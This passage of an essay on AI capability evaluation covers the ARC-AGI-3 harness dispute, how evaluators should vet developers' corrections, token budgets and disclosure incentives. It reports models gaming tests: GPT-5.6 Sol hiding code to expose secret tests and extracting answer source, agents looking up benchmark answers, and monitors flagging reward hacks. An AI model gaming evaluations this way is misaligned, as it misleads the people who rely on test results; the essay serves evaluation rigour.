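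A shared interface may also favour some models over others. The Decoder noted that ARC Prize's reply left open whether the harness reached OpenAI's model through an older kind of interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. If it did, the comparison between Sol and Opus 5 was not standardised in the way that matters, and OpenAI's complaint would be about a fault as well as a preference for other conditions. OpenAI advises developers to use its Responses API instead of its legacy Chat Completions API, but that advice does not establish which features Opus 5 had during its test.

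When ARC Prize tested Astra, the plain Standard harness also cost more than the Provider Adapter harness at every level of reasoning effort. At the highest level, it cost $26,098, compared with $17,332 for the adapter. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that both harnesses solved, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens in total and finished about 3.7 times as fast. Someone choosing a setup for real work would have little reason to pick the Standard harness, which was slower, more expensive and less successful.

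OpenAI overreaches when it goes from describing Sol to giving advice about rankings. It recommends that people who compare models rely on evaluations with the settings it used because, it says, these best match how people use ChatGPT and Codex. The settings do not match any other company's products, and OpenAI reported no runs of rival models with comparable memory features. In its playbook, OpenAI had asked for a shared harness or a set of harnesses chosen in advance. It chose these settings after seeing a low score and applied them to its own model.

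The 38.3% is evidence of what Sol can do in a setup close to OpenAI's products, while the official scores are evidence of how models perform with minimal help. Neither organisation has shown the other's number to be false. The test does not justify concluding from 7.8% that Sol cannot learn an unfamiliar game, or using 38.3% to rank Sol above a model that did not get the same settings.

### What ARC Prize did next

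On the day GPT-6 Astra launched in September, ARC Prize published results from both its Standard harness and the Provider Adapter harness, which lets a model use its provider's own context-management features. It promised to report both on its leaderboard from then on, clearly labeled.

ARC Prize did not explain in its post why it added the second harness. The post came about five weeks after OpenAI's complaint, but the idea may well be older than the complaint, since Chollet had already described "a lot of back and forth" with OpenAI over how to test its models, including compaction.

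The new results confirm that context management can greatly affect scores on this benchmark, but they do not show which part of it matters. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% under the Standard harness and 96.7% under the adapter. A model that does no private reasoning should have little of it to retain, so compaction or some other difference between the harnesses presumably accounts for much of the gain.

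#### Whether the Standard harness changed

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8% as the like-for-like comparison, rather than 99.9% and 7.8%. That is certainly the better pair, but it is fully like-for-like only if September's Standard harness was the same as July's official harness.

In July, OpenAI described a harness that discarded reasoning and dropped old messages, while in September, ARC Prize described one that lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Models could already keep notes before July. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, a set of ARC Prize posts from around the start of June, linked to an edit of ARC Prize's default prompt that explicitly invited models to carry context forward. OpenAI also mentioned brief notes in its account of the July harness.

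The public descriptions do not otherwise settle the matter. Neither ARC Prize's post on Astra nor its testing policy mentions a change to the Standard harness. ARC Prize's user documentation, *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, explains how to run the harness but has no change log. The code is open, so a version number beside each score would let any reader compare the July and September versions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends this kind of numbering, with one digit for bug fixes and another for significant design changes.

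#### Whether ARC Prize reran older models

As of 22 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page still listed GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.16%, the same scores as in July. The page shows no rerun of either model with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize therefore now offers the kind of test that OpenAI wanted, but GPT-5.6, the model that prompted OpenAI's complaint, has no published semi-private score from it.

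Several newer models score at or near the maximum. The page lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 96.37%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and GPT-6.2 at 100%. Others score far lower, such as xAI's Grok 4.7 at 10.05%. The page gives one ARC-AGI-3 score for each entry and does not name the harness. GPT-6's 99.95% must come from the Provider Adapter harness, but it is listed in the same column as Sol's 7.78% from the official harness. The column therefore can't show how much models improved between July and November.

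#### How Astra's runs fit the spending limit

In late November, ARC Prize's policy still limited semi-private runs to $10,000, but all twelve of Astra's listed runs exceeded that, costing between $17,332 and $49,791. ARC Prize also says in the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* that it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. None of these pages explains the discrepancy. ARC Prize may have made an exception, or raised the limit without updating the text.

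ARC Prize had run into the problem before. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8 had exceeded the $10,000 overall limit on the 55 semi-private games, and announced a hard maximum for each game in future. Spread evenly, the overall limit comes to about $180 a game. If the set still had 55 games in September, Astra's best Standard run cost about $475 a game.

The spending limit matters to the comparison because the budget is part of the setup. On its leaderboard, ARC Prize marks the remaining tasks as incorrect when a model cannot produce a full set of answers. A model that hits a spending limit could therefore lose points that a model allowed to exceed it would keep. It is unknown whether this happened to any of the older models. But OpenAI's own definition of a controlled comparison requires a fixed budget, and an evaluator who waives a cap for one model should say so next to the score.

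ARC Prize handled a similar case more clearly in December 2024 by reporting a score for each setup and how the setups differed. It had tested OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1, the first benchmark in the series. In an announcement that Willison (2024) reproduced on his blog, Chollet wrote that o3 scored 75.7% within the $10,000 limit and 87.5% in a configuration that used 172 times as much computing.

### Replace, add or leave unchanged

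When a developer asks for a changed setup, the evaluator can respond in three ways. The rule below follows from the distinctions above and from what went well and badly with ARC-AGI-3, though no standard sets it out.

| Outcome | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the score | The evaluator did not run the test it described, or it claimed to show the model's best performance and a credible setup does better. | The report says "high" reasoning effort and the logs say "low". |
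| Add a second labelled score | The original test was sound, and the new setup answers another question that readers have. | A model runs once in a shared harness and once with its provider's memory features. |
| Leave the score unchanged | The new setup brings in something that the test excludes on purpose, or it has no bearing on the claim. | A developer adds code tools to a test of unaided play. |

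The evaluator starts with its test plan and the claim it published. If the run departed from the plan, the evaluator repairs the run and replaces the score. If the fault affected other models, it repairs their runs too. For example, if ARC Prize had promised every model the same access to memory features but tested OpenAI's Sol through an interface that lacked them, it would be right to repair Sol's run and replace its score. The comparison with Opus 5 would then need a new run.

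If the run did follow the plan, the answer depends on the kind of claim. If the evaluation was meant to show what the model can do with the strongest setup, the evaluator has to accept a better setup, as long as the people the claim concerns could actually use it. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model fails at a hacking task, then learns that it succeeds with an ordinary memory setting turned on. The evaluator has to report the success as the main result, because the claim was about what a capable user could get from the model, and a capable user would turn the setting on.

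The evaluator should not change a standardised comparison for only one model. It can adopt an improvement for every model, rerun them all and start a new version of the table, as METR did with its time horizons. When that costs too much, or when the providers' features are too different to standardise, the evaluator should publish a second score instead. That score should meet Chollet's conditions, which are that the settings are general-purpose and open to all users, and that the report states them along with the cost. It also seems necessary to offer every developer the second test on the same terms, so that a developer can't get special treatment by complaining.

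By this rule, OpenAI's complaint justified adding a second labelled score but not replacing the first. ARC Prize arrived at the same arrangement for Astra. For Sol, it would still have to run the older model with the Provider Adapter harness, or at least put a note beside the 7.78%.

A second score is expensive, and evaluators should not produce one to end an argument. ARC Prize's six adapter runs of Astra cost about $118,000 in total at the prices it lists. A small organisation could limit itself to one reasoning level, or ask whether anybody besides the developer wants the answer. If nobody does, it leaves the score unchanged and explains why in writing, though it may still have to reword any claim the score doesn't fully support.

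The evaluator should choose among the three outcomes before it sees a new score, because the size of a gain should not decide the matter. A repaired prompt that adds two points may justify a replacement, while a new harness that adds 37 points, as the adapter did for Astra, may justify only a second row in the table. It also helps to have different people make the two kinds of decision. Staff can approve the repair of a faulty run, but a new test condition deserves a wider review because it changes what the organisation measures. ARC Prize has a panel of three academics who review its methods and policy but do not check every result, which is about the right level of oversight for new test conditions.

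Requests for a larger budget are the hardest to classify, because more money nearly always improves the score. If the evaluator published a limit in advance, a run that exceeds it belongs in a separate row, as with o3 in 2024. But if the report claimed to show the most that an attacker with $50,000 could achieve and the evaluator stopped at $10,000, the developer is right that the test doesn't support the claim. The evaluator then has to run the larger test and replace the score, or narrow the claim to $10,000.

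## Checking that a correction is real

Suppose a developer reports that a new memory setting raises its model's score from 40% to 52%, and the evaluator agrees that the setting suits the claim being tested. The extra 12 points may still have another cause. The server may now be running a newer version of the model, or the first run may have scored low by chance. The developer may have adjusted the setting until it fitted these particular tasks. The new setup may also have let the model find the answers.

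An evaluator can test these explanations in seven steps:

1. Confirm the model version and the serving path (the company, connection and settings through which the model's answers arrive).
2. Reproduce the original result with the original setup.
3. Apply the proposed changes one at a time, then together.
4. Tune only on tasks set aside for tuning.
5. Run the final setup once on held-out tasks, which nobody has used for tuning, and run the old setup beside it.
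6. Read the transcripts for reward hacking and leaked answers.
7. Try the same change on other models.

No standard sets out this whole sequence. The steps come from general guidance for evaluators and from cases where evaluators checked a particular complaint. The version check and reproduction come first because a mistake in either makes the later steps pointless.

### The model version and the original result

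In November 2025, while METR was testing OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it received one checkpoint (a saved state of the model) on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November, OpenAI told METR to treat the second as final. A day later, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR based its main results on runs made after the warning and sent OpenAI a draft on 14 November. If METR had also switched harnesses then, it could have credited the new harness with an improvement that came from removing the bug.

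The evaluator's own logs should show which version it tested. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and every relevant setting. It also asks them to tag each run with its purpose, so that nobody mistakes a debugging run for a final one. The serving path is harder to check, because a hosting company can change its settings and the overall score may not reveal the change. One practical test is to send a few tasks through both the original connection and one the developer vouches for, then compare the answers.

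The evaluator then reruns the old setup unchanged. If the score is now 51%, most of the developer's improvement has appeared without the new setting, and the evaluator should find out what else changed. The test itself may have changed. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* (Black, Arbeid and colleagues) asks contributors to UK AISI's test suite to fix the version of every software dependency and to consider replacing live websites with static copies. Without such precautions, an evaluator may be unable to reproduce its own result a few months later.

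When a developer reports that a task is broken, the evaluator has to find out whether anyone can solve it. Black and colleagues require a log in which a person or a leading model completes at least one sample from each category. If the log covers the disputed task, the evaluator can rerun the recorded solution. If that solution no longer passes, something in the task or the grader has broken.

### Testing changes separately and together

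To separate the effects of two settings, such as those OpenAI changed together on ARC-AGI-3, an evaluator needs to test four setups: neither change, each one alone, and both. Suppose the model solves 40% of the tasks with the old setup, 41% when only its reasoning is retained, 45% when only old messages are summarised, and 52% with both changes. The separate gains add up to six points, but the combined gain is twelve. An evaluator who tested each setting only on its own would miss half the effect, while testing them only together might lead the evaluator to credit the retained reasoning with a gain that it cannot produce alone.

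Five changes can be combined in 32 ways, which is usually too many to run. The evaluator can manage with twelve setups: the old one, the old one with each change alone, the one with all five changes, and the five that each leave out one change.

Some changes combine several features. A commercial coding tool, for example, has its own prompts, tools and planning routines, and an outsider may be unable to remove them one by one. The evaluator can still measure their combined effect, but it should attribute any gain to the whole combination, not to the one feature the developer mentioned.

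### Keeping tuning tasks and final tasks apart

A harness usually needs some adjustment before it works properly with a test. If the evaluator makes those adjustments while watching the score on the final tasks, it will end up with settings that suit those tasks and may do little elsewhere. The network ranks this among the most common and damaging mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the tasks into three sets:

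- An exploratory set of about 2 to 5 tasks, for trying things out by hand.
- A tuning set, typically 70 to 80% of the tasks, for choosing prompts and settings.
- An evaluation set, typically 20 to 30%, for the final reported result.

On a benchmark of 100 tasks, evaluators could use 4 for exploration, 72 for tuning and 24 for the final evaluation. The sets must not overlap, and evaluators should not look at the evaluation set while tuning. These percentages are only a rule of thumb. The absolute number of tasks for exploring and tuning is usually what matters, so an evaluator with a very large collection need not use three quarters of it for tuning.

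A developer may already have tuned its corrected setting on the public tasks, so the evaluator needs held-out tasks that the developer has not used. But if the developer chose the setting before it saw the benchmark, as with a default in one of its products, little is left to tune, and the evaluator can use nearly all the tasks for the final comparison.

Running the final setup once means carrying out one plan, which may include several attempts at each task. If the evaluator changes a prompt because it dislikes the result and then tries again, the held-out tasks have become tuning tasks, and the evaluator needs new held-out tasks.

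### Comparing the two setups task by task

Suppose the new setting needed no tuning, and the evaluator runs both setups on the same 100 tasks. The old setup solves 40 and the new one solves 52. These totals conceal some useful detail:

| | New setup solves | New setup fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old setup solves | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Old setup fails | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

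The new setup gained 18 tasks and lost 6. The other 76 came out the same both times, so they don't help decide which setup is better, and McNemar's test uses only the 24 that changed. If the two setups were equally good, each of those 24 tasks would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, and the chance of 6 or fewer losses would be 190,051 / 2²⁴, or about 1.1%. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.023.

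If the setting made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in 44 comparisons. That is fairly good evidence of a real effect, but the size of the effect is uncertain, with an approximate 95% interval for the gain of 3 to 21 percentage points.

An evaluator who compared only the totals, as if the two setups had been run on different tasks, would get a p-value of about 0.09. That calculation treats differences in task difficulty as noise, while the paired test removes them by comparing the two setups on each task.

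The paired test still needs enough tasks. If only 24 of the 100 tasks were available for the final run, the same pattern would produce about four gains and one loss, with a p-value of 0.38. The evaluator could run each task several times for a steadier result, but it should average the results for each task, because five attempts at one task are not equivalent to five different tasks. Similarly, if closely related tasks tend to succeed or fail together, the p-value will make the evidence look stronger than it is.

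For the final comparison, the evaluator should also rerun the old setup alongside the new one instead of reusing the original scores. Servers, software and websites may have changed since the original test. Developers also mostly complain about low scores, and some scores are low partly by chance. If the old setup solves 45% of tasks on average but scored 40% the first time, a rerun will score five points higher on average with no change to the setup. Reusing the original score would wrongly attribute those five points to the new setup.

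Alternating between the old and corrected setups over the same few days tests both under the same conditions. Rerunning the old setup also shows how many task results change by chance. If the rerun solves 12 tasks that the original run failed and fails 11 that the original solved, a handful of newly solved tasks is weak evidence for the developer's correction.

### Reading the transcripts

A statistical test can show that the new setup scores higher, but not that the model solved the tasks without cheating. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose a task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer. METR believes that the prompts in a harness and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so a new harness could raise a score by making cheating more common.

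The evaluator should start with the 18 gained tasks. If the model turns out to have cheated on five of them and nothing else changes, the new setup's score falls from 52% to 47%. The p-value for 13 gains against 6 losses is about 0.17, so most of the evidence for the correction is gone. The evaluator should also read the 6 losses, which may come from a tool failing in the new harness, and a sample of the tasks that both setups solved. It has to apply the same rules to both setups, or the review itself will create a difference between them.

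Evaluators should check especially carefully for leaked answers when a correction gives the model web search or wider access to files. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that Scale AI, another evaluator, caught models looking up benchmark answers. Performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix bugs in real software, users found agents searching the project's history for information about later versions of the code. NIST also says that researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks to measure cheating. An evaluator could add a few such tasks, since any apparent solution must be false.

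Software can help people review runs, but it can't replace human review. METR had an automated monitor scan 385 GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs. The monitor flagged 27 as possible reward hacks, and human reviewers confirmed 14 of them.

Transcripts also help the evaluator find ordinary bugs. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* lists bugs among the problems a pass rate can hide, because agent tests depend on so much software. If a developer blames a missing memory feature but the transcripts show a tool timing out, the evaluator should fix the tool before testing the feature.

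### Trying the change on other models

A change that helps the complaining developer's model may help every model equally. While testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR identified seven tasks that seemed unfair or broken. Leaving them out raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. It also raised the older GPT-5's by about the same proportion, 28%. These tasks had therefore lowered both estimates without putting the newer model at a greater disadvantage than GPT-5.

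If METR had removed the tasks for only one model, its results would have shown a false gap between models. An evaluator should therefore try a change on at least one other model, even when nobody else has complained.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) shows how to do this on a larger scale by applying the same three techniques to every model, benchmark and condition. Each attempt gets 5 to 30 million tokens, a summary replaces older messages once the record passes 130,000 tokens, and the model may submit up to 999 answers. A separate model ends the attempt when three or more submissions in a row are essentially the same. An evaluator who received these techniques as a correction would still want to test the 999 submissions separately, because they change what counts as success as well as how much the model can remember.

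### Whether a developer's own harness does better

One objection to METR's time horizons is that METR measures them with general-purpose harnesses, while Anthropic and OpenAI have put a great deal of work into their own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026, METR tested this objection by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. It already had a result for Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees what happened and acts again. It also had a result for GPT-5 in Triframe, in which some copies of the model give advice, some propose actions and others rate the proposals.

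METR compared the time horizons by recalculating them on many random resamples of the data, a method called bootstrapping. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe, METR's own harness, but the difference was not statistically significant.

METR also looked for faults that might have held back the developers' tools, Claude Code and Codex. It read transcripts from tasks on which these tools had done much worse than its own harnesses, and found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks. METR rescored those runs. This check could only help the developers' tools, but they still did not outperform METR's harnesses.

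Another possible explanation was the token budget, which was 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. With Claude Code, Opus 4.5's results had not clearly levelled off by the end. METR repeated that measurement with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

This is good evidence against a large advantage for either tool on METR's tasks, but it doesn't prove that the harnesses are equally good. METR reused earlier runs of its own harnesses, and it describes its adapted versions of the tools as rough. It also tested GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, a variant that might work better in Codex, though it doubted that the variant would more than double the time horizon. A smaller gain could still change a ranking. The tasks also may not suit the tools, because people normally use Claude Code and Codex interactively. GPT-5 sometimes finished a run in Codex by offering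 further help, even though there was no user to respond.

METR's earlier check on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was less favorable to the developer's tool, Codex. The model's estimated time horizon was under an hour in Codex and 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own harness, although the two sets of tasks were not identical. OpenAI still asks evaluators to run its models in Codex at least once. That is a reasonable way to catch a faulty harness, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that Codex will give the strongest result.

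#### CORE-Bench, where the harness mattered

On another benchmark, CORE-Bench, Claude Code made a very large difference to the same model. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project that compares models in shared harnesses, had published a score of 42% for Opus 4.5 with a harness called CORE-Agent. The researcher Nicholas Carlini told HAL that the model did much better in Claude Code and that some of the grading was wrong. HAL spent three days checking and agreed on both points, as it explained in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

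| Opus 4.5's harness | Original grading | Corrected grading |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 42% | No published score |
| Claude Code | 78% | 95% |

Moving to Claude Code added 36 points under the original grading, and correcting the grading added another 17. The grader had rejected some answers over tiny rounding differences and had marked valid readings of some vague tasks as wrong. HAL checked Opus 4.5's answers on eight such tasks by hand and accepted them. It removed a ninth task because a required dataset was no longer online.

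The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard gives a manually checked score only for the Claude Code run. CORE-Agent may have lost points to the same grading errors, so the change of harness may not explain the full rise from 42% to 95%. To complete the comparison, HAL would have to regrade the CORE-Agent run under the corrected rules.

Other models did not benefit in the same way:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
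|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Each score comes from a single run, and the spacing between possible scores implies that the benchmark has only 45 tasks. Opus 4.1's apparent loss of four tasks could be chance, but Opus 4.5's gain of 16 is much harder to explain that way.

The HAL team was unsure why the newer model gained so much. It suggested that Anthropic may have tuned the 4.5 models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, written for weaker models, now hindered the newer one. The team also had a private set of tasks from other papers, which it had planned to open once an agent passed 80%. Those tasks could show whether the gain carries over to new material.

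METR and HAL both tested Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and got very different results. CORE-Agent may be a worse harness for Opus 4.5 than ReAct, or Claude Code may be better suited to reproducing papers than to METR's tasks. Either way, an evaluator can't accept or reject a complaint about its harness based on someone else's benchmark.

### How much a larger budget explains

The strongest evidence for complaints that token budgets are too small comes from cyberattack tests. UK AISI tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. The largest gain from raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens was 59%. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps on the corporate network.

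Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each tenfold increase in budget improved it by a similar amount. If the pattern continued, repeating the gain from 10 million to 100 million tokens would take a budget of 1 billion. But nobody can tell from the curve whether it would continue, because a later step might need a skill the model lacks.

If performance is still rising, the evaluator should call the score a lower bound on what the model can do. But the developer can't use a rising curve to claim a score that nobody has measured.

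A small token budget can also distort the results of some tasks more than others. UK AISI points out that a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. On one of its simulated networks, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. A test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded only failures.

In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, UK AISI and the security company Irregular describe tests with larger token budgets on their private tasks. About 8% of UK AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Newer models used the extra tokens better than older ones, so a small fixed budget may understate how much the newer models have improved. UK AISI and Irregular caution that their samples were small and that the result may not hold outside cyber tasks.

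The benefit of a larger token budget seems to depend on the kind of task. On software tasks, METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. If a developer says the budget was too small, the evaluator should therefore test that claim on the kind of task in dispute.

An evaluator can often make a preliminary check without new runs by using the existing logs to calculate what the score would have been at each smaller token budget, counting every unfinished attempt as a failure. If the score stopped rising well before the limit, extra tokens probably won't help much. METR warns that some models get a reminder to submit when their tokens are nearly gone, which can cause the score to jump at the very end.

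When a developer blames failures on a limited budget, an evaluator can also use the logs to calculate the most that a larger budget could have raised the score. *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of the tasks perfectly within 100 steps and 76.5% within 200. Even if every attempt that reached the 200-step limit would eventually have succeeded, the score would be only 86.0%. At least 14% of the tasks therefore failed for reasons other than the step limit.

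### What only the developer knows

An outside evaluator can't verify some of a developer's explanations. If the developer keeps the model's private reasoning on its own servers, the evaluator can't check whether all of it carried over from one request to the next. The evaluator also can't see whether the developer trained the model on the test tasks or on a particular harness. HAL raised the possibility that Anthropic had tuned its models for Claude Code, but couldn't confirm it. The developer may also have internal results that contradict its complaint, or know of a better setup that it hasn't mentioned.

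The evaluator can ask the developer to answer such questions in writing. METR did this with an "assurance checklist" when it evaluated GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its capability measurements and monitoring results were not misleading.

METR used a similar checklist for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and published a summary of OpenAI's answers. Among other things, OpenAI assured METR that:

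- it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities in the model;
- it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning;
- it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results;
- it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically.

METR said it had not independently verified these answers and had assumed they were true. The answers are still useful because they commit the developer to a position. If OpenAI had later complained about METR's score and produced a much better harness, METR could have asked whether the company already had that harness when it gave the last assurance. However, the word "drastically" is open to interpretation. An evaluator could avoid this problem by asking for any technique that raises the score by more than a stated amount.

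Financial auditors have dealt with this kind of evidence for much longer. They ask a company's management for signed statements, called written representations, about matters such as whether the auditor has received all the relevant information. The British standard, the FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 580* (2009), treats these statements as necessary evidence but never as sufficient on their own. Getting a reliable statement also doesn't reduce the other checks an auditor must carry out. A later Irish version from the audit regulator IAASA (2022) keeps the rule in the same words.

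Several details of the British standard would suit AI evaluation. The statements must come from people with suitable responsibility and knowledge, and must be dated as close as practicable to the auditor's report. If a statement conflicts with other evidence, the auditor has to investigate and, if the conflict remains, reconsider how far to trust management's other statements. If management refuses to provide a statement, the auditor must discuss the refusal with management and reassess its integrity. For the most basic statements, a refusal means the auditor can't give an opinion on the accounts at all.

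An AI evaluator has less power than that, because a developer can often release its model without the evaluator's approval. But the evaluator can publish the questions it asked and note which ones the developer declined to answer. It should rely on a developer's assurance only where it can't run a test. If a developer promises that a new setting is harmless to other models, for example, the evaluator should try the setting on them.

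### What the checks cost and who should pay

Checking a correction can be expensive because it takes many runs, even if each one costs little. With a limit of 50 million tokens, UK AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. Testing two setups on 100 tasks, with three attempts at each, takes 600 runs, or about $6,000 at that average price. Repeating the test on five other models could bring the total to around $36,000, before staff time. Reading transcripts also takes skilled people away from other work, and HAL needed three days to check one correction on a benchmark of 45 tasks.

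A small evaluator can limit the expense by stopping as soon as a check fails, and by trying the change on the tuning tasks first and continuing only if it sees an effect there. For some tests, it can also look for a cheaper budget by calculating the cost per success at different budgets, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. UK AISI and Irregular found that this figure falls as the budget grows, because more attempts succeed, and then rises as the extra tokens go to attempts that will fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible starting point, though a test of the most a model can do may need a larger one.

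No agreed rule exists for who should pay. It seems fair for evaluators to pay to fix their own mistakes, such as a wrong setting or a faulty grader, and for developers to pay when their servers caused the problem. Developers should normally also pay for any test they want beyond the published plan.

A developer's payment for the test creates a conflict of interest. The evaluator can reduce it by requiring the developer to pay before anyone knows the result and to cover both the old setup and the new one, and by running the test itself and publishing whatever it finds. Payment in computing credits avoids some of the problems with cash. METR already works in a similar way. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens.

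Making every developer pay to have its corrections checked would favour the richest ones, which could afford to contest each disappointing score. The evaluator should therefore reserve some money for checking the corrections with the best evidence, including those from developers that can't pay.

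## Which errors developers have reason to report

An evaluator can only check the corrections it receives. OpenAI looked into its ARC-AGI-3 runs because Sol's score seemed too low compared with Sol's other results. If a fault in the test had inflated the score instead, OpenAI would have had less reason to look and little to gain from reporting what it found.

### What a developer wants from each kind of result

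Developers want high scores on commercial benchmarks. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, states that leaderboard performance translates directly into market position, investment and regulatory attention.

A developer may prefer a low score on a dangerous-capability test. AI companies' safety policies often require expensive measures, such as tighter security or a delayed release, when a model reaches a capability threshold, so a result just under the threshold can save a lot of money. In a safeguard test, the developer wants the safeguards to look strong. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that robust safeguards can make a model easier to deploy. They also see a tension between a model's commercial usefulness and its audit performance, which could tempt a developer to submit one version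 for testing and sell another.

| Type of result | Error the developer gains by reporting | Error the developer gains by ignoring | Reasons to report both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial benchmark | The score is too low. | The score is too high. | Customers and rivals can repeat the test and expose an inflated score. |
| Dangerous-capability test near a threshold | The model looks more dangerous than it is. | The test missed a dangerous ability. | The company may be liable for misuse, and it needs to know which safeguards to build. |
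| Safeguard test before release | The safeguards look too weak. | The test attack was weaker than a real one. | Outsiders may break the safeguards soon after release. |
| Propensity test | A faulty prompt makes the model look deceptive. | The model behaved well only because it recognised the test. | The company uses the model itself and could suffer the harm. |

The table shows developers' interests, but their behaviour may not follow them. The staff who decide whether a model is safe to release need accurate estimates, regardless of what the marketing department would prefer. A company may also like being known for building the most powerful model, which makes a high score on a hacking test partly good publicity. So an evaluator shouldn't assume that every developer wants every danger score to be low.

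OpenAI has volunteered at least one finding that makes its models look more dangerous. It reported that compaction helped GPT-5.5 in simulated cyberattacks, so an evaluator who switches compaction on will probably find the model more capable at such attacks.

The same example shows one way to check whether a developer is even-handed. A harness that discards a model's reasoning can lower the model's score on both a puzzle benchmark and a hacking test. If the developer reports the fault to the benchmark's organisers, the evaluator running the hacking test can ask why the developer did not report it to them too. There may be an innocent reason, since different teams often deal with different evaluators, but asking takes little effort.

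### When silence counts as bad news

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a seller knows more about a product than the buyer and can choose what to reveal. Two papers from 1981 reached an optimistic conclusion.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have said "at least three". A seller who claims "at least six" must have exactly six, since one with seven would have claimed seven. Buyers assume the lowest number consistent with the seller's words, so the seller does best by giving the true number.

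In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more commission the more he sells. He can conceal any of the data but can't misreport it. Buyers assume that whatever he conceals is unfavourable, so he discloses everything that matters to their decision.

If these conditions held in AI evaluation, an evaluator could treat a developer's silence about a flattering score as an admission that the score was too high. A rule requiring developers to disclose errors would add little, because they would already be doing it. But the conditions are hard to meet. Disclosures have to be easy to make and verify, and buyers have to know that the seller has the information. Milgrom makes the last condition explicit by assuming that buyers can check both the salesman's data and his claim to have reported everything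 he knows. An evaluator usually can't check whether a developer has reported everything.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Similarly, an evaluator with time to investigate only three complaints should expect to receive the three that would help the developer most.

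### When nobody knows whether the developer looked

Milgrom suggested a model in which buyers can't verify how much the seller knows, but he did not pursue it. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why company managers withhold facts, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. His *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (2015) restates the assumptions used in this line of research. The seller receives information only some of the time. A seller who has information can disclose it truthfully or keep quiet, while a seller who has none can't prove that. Buyers therefore can't tell a quiet seller with bad news from one with no news.

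Suppose 100 evaluations each have a published score of 60, and the developer checks half of them for errors. Each check gives the developer proof of the score a sound test would have produced, which is equally likely to be 40, 50, 60, 70 or 80. The developer wants readers to believe the score is as high as possible, and readers know this.

| What happened | Evaluations | Average true score | What the developer does |
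|---|---|---|---|
| It did not check | 50 | 60 | Stays silent |
| It found that the true score is 40 | 10 | 40 | Stays silent |
| It found that the true score is 50 | 10 | 50 | Stays silent |
| It found that the true score is 60 | 10 | 60 | Confirms the published score |
| It found that the true score is 70 | 10 | 70 | Reports the error |
| It found that the true score is 80 | 10 | 80 | Reports the error |

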